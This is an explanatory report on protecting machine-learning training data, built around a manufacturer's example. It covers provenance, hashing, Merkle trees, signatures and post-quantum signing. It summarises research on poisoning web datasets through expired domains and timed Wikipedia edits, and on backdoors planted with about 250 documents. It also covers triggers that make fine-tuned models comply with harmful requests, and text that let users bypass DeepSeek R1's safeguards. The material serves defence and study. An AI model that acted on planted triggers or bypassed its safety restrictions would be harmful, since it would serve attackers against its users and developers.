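# Updating data-handling procedures and infrastructure for threats to machine-learning systems

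## How machine learning changes what data security must protect

Machine learning produces programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down. The result is a model, a file of numbers (its weights) used to turn an input, such as a sentence or an hour of sensor readings, into an output. Organisations have long protected their data with passwords, encryption, backups and rules about who may open which file. Those procedures mostly guard against theft and destruction. Once an organisation trains a model on its data, the data also determines what the model does, so an outsider who can alter the data can change how the software behaves.

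Security specialists usually describe what they protect as confidentiality (only people entitled to information can read it), integrity (data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (systems work when people need them). In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply these terms to AI. Confidentiality covers the model's weights, the training data and whatever users type and receive, while integrity covers the weights, the training data and the machines that train and run the model. They judge that integrity gets too little attention for the most advanced systems. Companies mostly maintain availability without prompting, because an outage immediately costs them revenue.

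### One company's data, from sensor to model

Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer runs two machine-learning systems. One reads vibration and temperature logs from the factory's presses and warns when a press will probably break down within two weeks. The other is a chatbot that answers employees' questions from the company's manuals, service reports and emails. Both are produced by a training pipeline, the series of steps from collecting, cleaning and labelling data to training, deploying and updating the model. At every step, some people and programs can write data and some can read it.

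During collection, the sensors write readings to a central log. Anyone who controls a sensor can also write to the log, including the vendor that services the sensor remotely. Technicians write the maintenance notes, and the company's data engineers can read all of this data. For the assistant, the company downloads a language model that another firm trained, largely on public web text written by millions of strangers.

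Cleaning and labelling come next. Scripts fill gaps and drop duplicate rows, and then a contractor hired by the manufacturer marks each stretch of log as "healthy" or "failed soon after". The contractor can now read raw production data and, by writing the labels the failure model learns from, decide what counts as a failure.

During training, a program reads the whole labelled set and writes the model file. An engineer with full rights on the training server can read everything on it and replace that file. The assistant is fine-tuned, which means an existing model is trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Here the dataset is ten years of service tickets that contain customers' names.

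Deploying the assistant increases the number of people who can read the company's data and the number who can add to it. When an employee asks a question, the assistant searches a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, for material to use in its answer. If the assistant can open the folder of supplier contracts, an employee who isn't allowed to open that folder might still receive a sentence from it. And if the store includes incoming email, anyone who knows the company's email address can add text to the store by sending a message.

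The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) treats maintenance as a separate stage after training and deployment. Presses wear and products change, so the manufacturer retrains its failure model every month on the newest logs. Live sensor readings therefore become training data, and anyone who can alter them can influence the model at the next monthly retraining. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in programs that monitor industrial plants for intrusions. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in its signals. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector miss a real attack later.

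### What older procedures did not have to handle

A false record in a training set can affect a model's answers about everything that resembles it, whereas in an ordinary database it gives a false answer about that record alone. As Banerjee and Aarne point out, developers of conventional software write explicit instructions, and security tools can flag a line that somebody has altered. A poisoned training example slightly changes the model's weights and leaves no altered line to find. The worst case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, so the model can pass every accuracy test whose inputs lack that trigger.

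Second, a trained model retains some of its training data. The manufacturer can lock away the service tickets after fine-tuning, but parts of them may survive in the weights. Training data extraction means getting a model to reproduce passages it was trained on. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. This can do harm by itself, since presence in the dataset of a study of patients with a rare disease reveals the diagnosis. Better engineering will not simply remove the problem, because a model must memorise some training labels to come close to the lowest achievable error on new cases, according to a result by the researcher Vitaly Feldman that Vassilev and colleagues cite. Developers can reduce the exposure with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a model and therefore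 how much the model can reveal about that record, though this usually makes the model less accurate.

These two weaknesses can make each other worse. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks in both directions between data and models, cites experiments in which poisoned training data made a model more vulnerable to membership inference. A team that treats poisoning as an integrity problem and privacy as a confidentiality problem, with a separate owner for each, could miss this connection.

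Data can also act as code or as instructions. Developers share a model by bundling it into a portable file, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that attackers can add malicious code to the file, which runs when somebody loads it. With a language model, plain text can be enough for an attack, because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands that an attacker typed into a form. When the manufacturer's assistant retrieves a supplier's email, it may treat a sentence in the email as an instruction.

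Finally, training is hard to undo. An administrator who finds a bad row in a database can delete it or restore a backup. To remove a record's influence from a model with certainty, engineers have to retrain it, either from scratch or from a copy saved before the record was used. Methods that need less computation adjust the weights to cancel the influence approximately, but they give weaker guarantees. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends diluting poisoned data with extra clean data, but notes that this works only during training. A buyer of a finished model can't count on further training to remove a problem either. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

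### Attacks, accidents and drift

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data so that a model trained on it, or a system that looks things up in it, behaves as an attacker wants. A parts supplier might send the manufacturer false "healthy" readings so that the failure model overlooks the supplier's weak bearings. Leakage means that information reaches people who have no right to it, as when the assistant tells a visitor a customer's name from an old service ticket. Tampering is any unauthorised change to data, models or code the company holds, such as an intruder swapping the model file on the server.

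Attackers can poison a model by tampering with its data, but they can also do it without breaking into anything. The supplier had permission to send readings, and anyone can publish false text on their own website, where a developer's data-collection program will later pick it up.

Bad data often involves no attacker. A technician can corrupt a training set by logging a breakdown against the wrong press. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance matches risks to NIST's attack codes, but gives low-quality data no code because it is "not an intentional attack". Deployed models can also face data drift, in which the data they receive changes over time from the data they were trained on. NSA gives the example of an upstream system that switches from miles to kilometres.

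According to the same guide, gradual change in data is more likely to be drift, and abrupt change is more likely to be poisoning. This seems a weak test. The guide's own example of drift, a switch of units, is abrupt. The attack on plant detectors is gradual and exploits the retraining that operators do because of drift. A backdoor may not change any average at all. An alarm on changed data gives staff a reason to investigate, but they need records to find the cause.

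### Records, fingerprints and narrow permissions

Provenance records where data came from, who changed it and when, so the manufacturer can trace a strange batch of readings to one vendor's sensors. Lineage records which datasets and which versions went into which model, so the manufacturer can then list the models it has to retrain. An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, models and software that went into an AI system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require one from suppliers and to maintain their own.

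A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The manufacturer computes a hash when the month's logs arrive, stores it where nobody who can edit the logs can access it, and computes it again just before training. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed since the first one was computed. The check cannot detect earlier changes, so a file that was already poisoned when it arrived still passes.

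A digital signature is cryptographic proof that a named key holder approved a specific set of data. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NSA advises organisations to sign the original data and to have each person who revises it sign the revision. A signature cannot prove that the signer was honest or correct, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign any data in the key holder's name.

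Least privilege means giving each person, program and model only the access its task requires. The labelling contractor gets sensor logs without customer names and has no account on the training server. The training program can read the dataset but not alter it. The assistant searches with the permissions of the employee who is asking, so it cannot quote a contract that the employee isn't allowed to open.

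### A common vocabulary for attacks

NIST published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025 under the number AI 100-2 E2025. It is a voluntary reference with no legal force. It separates predictive systems, like the failure model, from generative ones, like the assistant, and classifies attacks by the stage at which the attacker strikes, the goal, the access the attacker has and how much the attacker knows. Where security specialists usually say confidentiality, the taxonomy says privacy, and it counts theft of the model itself under that heading. The main classes are these:

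| Attacker's goal | Attacks during training | Attacks on the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown: stop the system being useful | Poisoning that degrades the model on all inputs | Inputs that eat up computing time; planted instructions that block a function |
| Integrity violation: make outputs serve the attacker | Targeted poisoning, which changes answers on a few chosen inputs; backdoor poisoning | Evasion, which disguises an input so that the model misclassifies it; prompt injection |
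| Privacy compromise: obtain restricted information | Backdoor poisoning of generative models | Training data extraction; membership inference; model extraction, which copies a model by querying it |
| Misuse enablement (generative systems only): get round limits on use | Poisoning that plants a phrase to unlock forbidden answers; fine-tuning that strips out refusals | Jailbreaking, which overrides the limits through the prompt |

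Prompt injection uses text to override a model's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. In the indirect form, a third party hides the text in a document or web page that the model will read, and the user is often the victim. The taxonomy puts supply-chain attacks, such as poisoning a model before others download it, under a separate heading.

The access each attack needs corresponds closely to the manufacturer's lists of writers and readers. Data poisoning requires some control over training data, and indirect prompt injection requires control of a document the assistant will retrieve. Extraction and membership inference can require only the ability to ask questions. The taxonomy leaves out ordinary intrusions into the computers on which AI runs, because older security frameworks already cover them. It therefore has no entry for the theft of a password that opens the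 training server. If the thief then alters the trained model to plant malicious behaviour in it, that counts as model poisoning, which the taxonomy does include.

### How often such attacks happen

The evidence on how often organisations suffer data poisoning is poor. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* both cite the same survey, in which 26% of about 3,000 security managers in the two countries said their organisations had suffered it. The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey for ISMS.online, which sells a compliance platform. The figure is self-reported, and poisoning is hard to detect in large datasets, so it would be odd if a quarter of organisations knew they had suffered it. Some respondents may have counted bad data of any origin as poisoning.

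Official statements add little evidence of actual attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says adversaries are already poisoning training data, and cites joint reporting on AI data security and 2025 research that found several organisations affected. NSA's joint guide to AI data security bases its account of poisoned web datasets on 2023 research into what attackers could do, not on recorded attacks. Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, reports that 3,934 business and technology leaders told the consultancy PwC that attacks on AI systems are the cyber threat they feel least ready for. This survey measures leaders' concern, not how often such attacks occur.

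IBM's annual breach study, which the Ponemon Institute conducts, has a clearer basis. In IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), more than 20% of organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. (The "one in four" in the title refers to attackers who use AI as a tool.) The figure was 13% a year earlier in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), and Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* adds that another 8% did not know whether attackers had compromised their AI. All 602 organisations in the 2026 sample had suffered a data breach, so the 2026 figure represents more than 120 breached organisations and does not give a rate for organisations in general.

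The most common causes in the same study were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), at 27%, and misconfigured cloud services, also at 27%. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI. By comparison, 40% of organisations in the study reported using access controls on AI models and data. This suggests that organisations with an AI-related breach were more likely to lack these controls, although the two questions may not match exactly and the comparison cannot prove cause.

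Few poisoning cases are documented. Vassilev and colleagues say such attacks are difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but they list several that succeeded or came close. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails trying to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, until it misclassified that ransomware family. Banerjee and Aarne add a case from 2025, in which a lone researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, and users could then bypass its safety restrictions. The three older attacks took place after release and relied on the system continuing to learn from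 what outsiders sent it, and the manufacturer's monthly retraining allows the same kind of attack.

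## Public web datasets whose contents can be swapped after publication

Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal all kept learning from what outsiders sent them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained once on a published dataset is often vulnerable too, even though publication seems to stop attackers from adding anything. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter some training data and studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could actually get altered data into the datasets that other people use, and found two cheap ways to do it.

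### Buying the websites behind a dataset

Many of the largest image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion addresses with a caption for each. The images themselves would fill several hundred terabytes, and publishing copies would raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone training on the dataset therefore downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list.

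In split-view poisoning, the maintainer and the later user receive different content from the same address. When the holder of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone else can register the name and put new files at the old addresses. An attacker who does this can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, but controls every image that later users download from that domain.

To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which expired ones were for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. (The paper's table gives slightly lower minimums, which appear below.) About $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images.

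| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | Share for sale at $1,000 | Cryptographic hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | at least 0.32% | Yes, but most download tools ignored them |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | at least 0.61% | Yes, but most download tools ignored them |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | at least 0.08% | Added after the study |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | at least 0.05% | Added after the study |
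| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | at least 0.10% | No |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | at least 0.02% | No |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it was released, because its maintainers took almost a year to collect the addresses and some of the domains expired in the meantime.

An old list is dangerous only if people still download from it. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests for images, and answered each with a "not found" error. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

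They also tested whether such small shares matter by replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, on their own machines and training a model that matches images with text. In 60% of trials, the model misclassified a picture they had chosen in advance. When they tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. Language models can be just as sensitive. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

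Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched CC3M and LAION-400M for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The only match in CC3M belonged to a domain speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. This paired advertisements with unrelated captions, which makes bad training data, but it was not deliberate poisoning. They found no match in LAION-400M, but they examined only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with at least one changed image. The results are decent evidence against a large campaign, but the search could easily have missed a small one.

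### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live site. Instead, it publishes complete snapshots, which it makes on the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition. Language-model developers rely heavily on these snapshots. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model.

Volunteers usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes the edit just before the article is copied. A volunteer may undo it soon afterwards, but the snapshot keeps the false text permanently. Wikipedia's software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about half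 an hour.

They then examined 18 months of edit history and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these two measurements, they calculated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. This is an estimate, because the team changed nothing on Wikipedia. They expect limits on editing speed and bans on offending addresses to keep a mass campaign well below that figure. These measures would do less to stop someone who targeted a dozen articles and tried each several times.

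Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier targets because the software copies them faster and more predictably. Of the 35 other languages the team studied, 22 were more exposed than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Developers of models for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia because they have less other text to use.

### What the maintainers changed

After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B began publishing a cryptographic hash of every image. LAION-5B's earlier hashes covered only the text of the URL and caption, so they would still have matched if someone had swapped the image. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

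Publishing hashes protects a dataset's users only if someone checks the downloaded files against them. PubFig and FaceScrub had included hashes for years, but "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

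For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of articles from malicious edits timed to be copied before moderators can revert them. A more thorough option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections from that period. Moderators catch about half of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. In May 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies still described the snapshots as taken at known times. Anyone who trains on Wikipedia should assume that they need to guard against malicious edits themselves.

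### A procedure for data from outside

Suppose the manufacturer wants a camera system that spots cracked bearings and plans to start from a public image dataset. Its engineers should download the images once and keep them, because a stored picture stays the same when a domain changes hands. Carlini and colleagues call this the simplest defence but consider it unrealistic for publishers of huge datasets because of cost and legal problems. A company that keeps a copy for its own training stores less and distributes nothing, but it still needs to check that it is allowed to keep the images.

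If the maintainer publishes hashes, the download program checks each image against its published hash and discards any that don't match. Otherwise, the engineers compute their own hashes when the images arrive, but these can't detect swaps made before then.

New files go first to a quarantine machine with no connection to the training server. There, software scans them for malicious code, damage and unusual patterns in the labels, and a person looks through a sample. The delay also helps, because the company could hold a Wikipedia snapshot for a few days, then check the public edit history and drop passages that editors have since reverted. This would give it most of the benefit of the delay that Carlini and colleagues proposed, without any action by Wikipedia.

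Files that pass quarantine enter the approved dataset, and nobody edits them directly after that. Engineers propose any additions, relabeling or removals, and a second person inspects each change and approves it with a separate key. NSA's guide does not include this second approval, but it seems worthwhile because without it one bribed employee or one stolen key would be enough to produce a poisoned dataset with a valid signature. The second person can check fifty changed labels one by one, but for fifty million new images they can only confirm that the quarantine tests ran and look at a sample.

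Each approved version becomes a release, and the approvers sign its hash together with its version number and date. The version number prevents an attacker from replacing the current release with an older one that has a valid signature but still contains records the company has removed.

Every change to the dataset goes into an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to alter or delete old ones. The NSA recommends giving even a cropped or resized image a new entry instead of overwriting the original. The people who manage the dataset should have no administrative rights over the log, because an insider could then change both.

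Just before training, the program checks the release's signature and hashes again. If a check fails, it stops, and NSA advises a full audit of the database before anyone tries again. During a download, the program can drop a mismatched image and continue, because web pages change all the time. The rule before training is stricter because nothing in the company's own approved store should change without a logged approval.

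### Checking a million records against one hash

The manufacturer could compute a single hash of the whole dataset, which would show whether any of a million records had changed, but not which one. Every check would also require rereading all the data. A list of a million separate hashes would identify the changed record, but anyone checking a single record against a signature would need the entire list.

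A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining the separate hashes in pairs until only one remains. Take four entries from the failure model's training data, each consisting of a stretch of sensor log and its label:

1. Compute a hash of each record, including its label. This gives four hashes.
2. Join the hashes of records 1 and 2 and compute a hash of the result. Do the same for records 3 and 4. Two hashes remain.
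3. Join these two and compute a hash of the result. This last hash is the root, and the approvers sign it.

Now somebody changes the label of record 3 from "failed soon after" to "healthy". The table shows the effect, with invented codes much shorter than real hashes:

| Hash of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | a1f0 | a1f0 |
| Record 2 | 7c3e | 7c3e |
| Record 3 | 52d9 | **e80b** |
| Record 4 | 19b4 | 19b4 |
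| Records 1 and 2 combined | c66a | c66a |
| Records 3 and 4 combined | 3fd1 | **90a7** |
| Root | d24e | **6b15** |

The new root does not match the signed one, so the check fails. To find the changed record, an engineer compares the old and new trees from the top down, following the hashes that differ until they lead to record 3.

An auditor can also check record 3 without seeing the other records. The auditor hashes record 3, combines that hash with the hash of record 4, combines the result with the joint hash for records 1 and 2, and compares the outcome with the signed root. Each doubling of the dataset adds one level to the tree and one hash to the check, so checking one record out of a million (roughly 2^20) takes about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, these take up 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for the full list of hashes.

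### A signed pipeline for vehicle sounds

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, combined these parts in a design for a model that identifies vehicles by their sound. He first demonstrated the problem on about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. After he relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars, the trained model mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

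Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign here because trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings. Getting every truck wrong would lower it by at most 2.7 percentage points. The manufacturer has the same difficulty because breakdowns are rare in its logs, yet they are what its model has to recognise.

The experiment is small, with one compact model and three runs per setting. The 48 labels covered about 26% of the trucks in the training set, so the result is less surprising than the "0.5%" figure makes it seem. Dahme also reports relabelling 192 trucks at the highest setting, which looks wrong because the training set held only about 182.

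In the proposed defence, each stage of the training pipeline signs its output, and the next stage checks the signature before using the data. Once software has converted the recordings into the numerical features that the model learns from, it builds a Merkle tree in which the hash for each record is

SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of the recording ‖ hash of the features)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and ‖ joins items end to end. The hash has to include the label because an attacker can flip a label without changing the recording. The root goes into an append-only log, and the training program recomputes it before loading any data. In Dahme's implementation, the program aborts if the label file has been altered.

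Cryptographic checks of this kind can miss an attack by a compromised labelling vendor, one of the attackers Dahme considers. A vendor who flips the labels before the first signature will get a valid signature on false labels. A table of accuracy by vehicle type would expose that attack, as Dahme's own comparison of defences indicates, so Dahme goes too far in concluding that cryptographic checks are the only reliable defence. The manufacturer needs both the checks and the table, plus a second contractor to relabel a sample of the rare cases.

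### What a matching hash leaves open

Hashes could not have stopped the text that reached DeepSeek R1 from public code repositories, because it was already malicious when its author posted it. General web crawls are exposed to such text throughout, since nobody reviewed an original version. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image's caption only if the two appear together on many separate websites, which raises the attacker's costs. The NSA advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't examine it properly.

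Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared their original 2018 download of CC3M with the images at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners resize, crop and recompress pictures, and each of these edits changes the hash. A perceptual hash, which COYO-700M includes, stays the same when a picture changes slightly, so it would save many of those images. But an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original, so it offers little protection against deliberate swaps. Unless a copy was stored at collection, someone who downloads an old list therefore has to choose between losing most of the images and accepting unverified ones.

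An organisation that stores its own copy of a dataset may later have to delete some or all of it. If a maintainer withdraws a dataset over illegal content, as happened with LAION-5B, copies on other people's servers remain until somebody deletes them. Privacy law can also require a company to erase a person's data on request, but append-only storage is designed to prevent erasure. NSA recommends append-only storage "where feasible" and acknowledges that organisations may need to delete older material, but it doesn't explain how to reconcile the two.

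A workable compromise is to keep the data in ordinary storage and put only hashes in the permanent log. If the manufacturer deletes record 3 but keeps its hash, an auditor can still check records 1, 2 and 4 against the old root. The remaining hash may still reveal that a certain customer was in the data, because anyone who suspects this could write out the likely record, compute its hash and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing, and deleting that number along with the record, prevents such guessing. The company's lawyers would need to assess whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data. Later training runs need a new release without the record, and any model already trained on it has to be dealt with separately.

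### Choosing a signature algorithm

A digital signature is secure only as long as outsiders can't work out the secret key from the public one. Two common signature schemes, Ed25519 and ECDSA, use elliptic curves to prevent this, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could break them. No one has such a computer yet, but a company may need its provenance records for a decade or more. Dahme describes an attacker who collects signed dataset records today and forges new ones once the algorithm is broken, creating a false history for a model still in use. The NSA already recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training and fine-tuning data in its 2025 guide. Dahme's design uses ML-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST standardised in 2024.

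The advice became more pressing in December 2026. On 2 December, the White House cyber office and two US security agencies disclosed in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. They have moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

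Which algorithms are affected can still only be inferred. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes from the algorithms NSA wants operators to find and replace that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one behind Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because NSA's earlier guidance already specified larger curves and long RSA keys, so the same preference now needn't reflect a new attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that NIST's statement of 3 December named no algorithms either, though it urged organisations to move faster and promised an earlier retirement date for the older standards. The manufacturer can act without knowing who is right, since both readings lead to ML-DSA.

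The label "post-quantum" doesn't guarantee that a signature scheme is secure. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. HAWK was still a candidate under evaluation at NIST, and no production system was at risk. A company should therefore choose a finished standard over a promising candidate. It should also record which algorithm produced each signature and keep the signing code in one place, so that it can replace ML-DSA if that ever fails too. ML-DSA comes in several strengths. Dahme uses the middle one, ML-DSA-65, but US national security systems require the strongest, ML-DSA-87, which matters to a manufacturer with defence customers.

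Re-signing old datasets takes relatively little work because one signature covers a whole release, whether it holds four records or a million. Dahme's design keeps SHA-256 unchanged, since quantum computers threaten it far less than they threaten elliptic-curve cryptography. The manufacturer can recompute the root of each old release, compare it with the entry in the append-only log and sign it again with ML-DSA. The training program must then reject the old signatures, or an attacker who learns to forge them could still use the forgeries.

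## Poisoned text in training data: the 250-document and Phantom Transfer experiments

Hashes cannot detect text that was already malicious when it arrived, so a person or a program has to inspect the text itself. Two groups of experiments suggest that this inspection often fails. The 250-document experiments used poison that anybody would recognise, but so little of it that a reader would probably never come across it. The Phantom Transfer experiments used datasets made up entirely of poisoned examples, and a filter given a full description of the attack still let at least 94% of them through.

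### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of general text, mostly web pages. Later stages, which include fine-tuning, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are safer because developers train them on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poison to reach the same percentage.

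Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. The usual training set had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size. They ran every combination three times.

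The backdoor was deliberately harmless. It was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that unlocks dangerous answers can be detected only once a model has learned to refuse them. They measured perplexity, which is high when tokens are hard to predict from the preceding text. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text was visibly incoherent.

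The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter models, yet they needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The backdoor also tended to appear after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text lay between them.

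Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate. In a further test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the trigger switched the answer from English to German, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. The team fitted a formula to those runs:

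success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^p)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and p is the number of poisoned ones. Solving for p shows that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the p needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The formula gives lower absolute numbers than the team observed, probably because the published constants are rounded. The team also warns that other formulas would fit the data.

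These results do not establish 250 as a safety threshold, so a company could not conclude that it was safe even if it knew it had only 100 poisoned documents. When the team changed how strongly each example adjusted GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success varied between 20 and 90. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison in its pretraining runs varied with model size and how far training had progressed.

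### What later training removes

Training a model on clean data after poisoned data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching behaviour in Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been distributed, and they say they have too few runs to explain why. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

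Corrective training works faster if the developer knows what to correct. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. The team could write these examples because it had planted the backdoor and knew that it involved German. A developer who suspects an unknown backdoor would not know which examples to write.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the full, realistic sequence of later training that turns a model into a product, and that they tested only simple behaviours. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

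Later work has partly filled the gap, with mixed results. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a harmful backdoor planted only in pretraining data could survive later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters. It survived better in the larger models, and most of the tests used far more than 250 poisoned documents. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a general preference for one company over its rival, with no trigger. After clean instruction training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones less than 15%. The two results may be compatible, because ordinary training examples give a model practice at answering without a bias but almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to change how the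 model responds to it.

### Searching for 250 documents by hand

Suppose a company has a dataset of N documents, of which k are poisoned, and an employee reads a random n of them. The chance of coming across at least one poisoned document is very nearly

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, an employee who reads 10,000 at random has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.999^250) of finding at least one. To reach a 95% chance, the employee would have to read about 119,000. At a minute each, that would take almost 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. These estimates assume that the employee recognises the poison on sight.

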